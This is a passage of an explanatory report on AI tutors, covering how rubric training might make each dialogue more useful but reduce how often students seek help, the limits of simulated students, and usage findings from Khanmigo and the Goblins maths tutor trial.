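Rubric training could raise a tutor's score on every dialogue and still make it less helpful to students overall, if the extra questions lead them to seek help less often. For example, if each conversation became 20 per cent more useful but students sought help a quarter less often, use would fall from Khanmigo's 17 per cent to 12.75 per cent. The total benefit would then fall from 0.17 to 0.153, in units of the original benefit per conversation. The changes in usefulness and use are invented, but the supervisors in the Eedi trial did report that students lost interest when the questions went on too long.

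This drawback doesn't show up with a simulated student, which replies whenever the program prompts it. Developers could penalise the tutor for conversations that the simulated student abandons, but this would help only if the simulated student gave up when real students do. Records of when real students stop replying would be a better basis for the penalty, provided that developers could distinguish students who were frustrated from those who had understood and moved on.

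Making the tutor more visible may not be enough to get students to use it. In January 2026 Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that it opened by default soon after the page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it. They also describe a trial in American elementary schools in which human tutors encouraged pupils to use an AI reading platform. The pupils used it more, but their reading scores did not rise.

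Teachers' control over the work may help more. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports on a study of Goblins, a mathematics tutor that students could talk to aloud, with 6,000 middle school students in Arizona. Teachers chose the problems, and half the students solved at least two a week over the school year. Those students scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. The study cannot show that the tutor caused the difference, because more motivated students may have used it more and learned more anyway. It does show that regular light use is achievable, although only 6 per cent of students used Goblins for at least half an hour a week.
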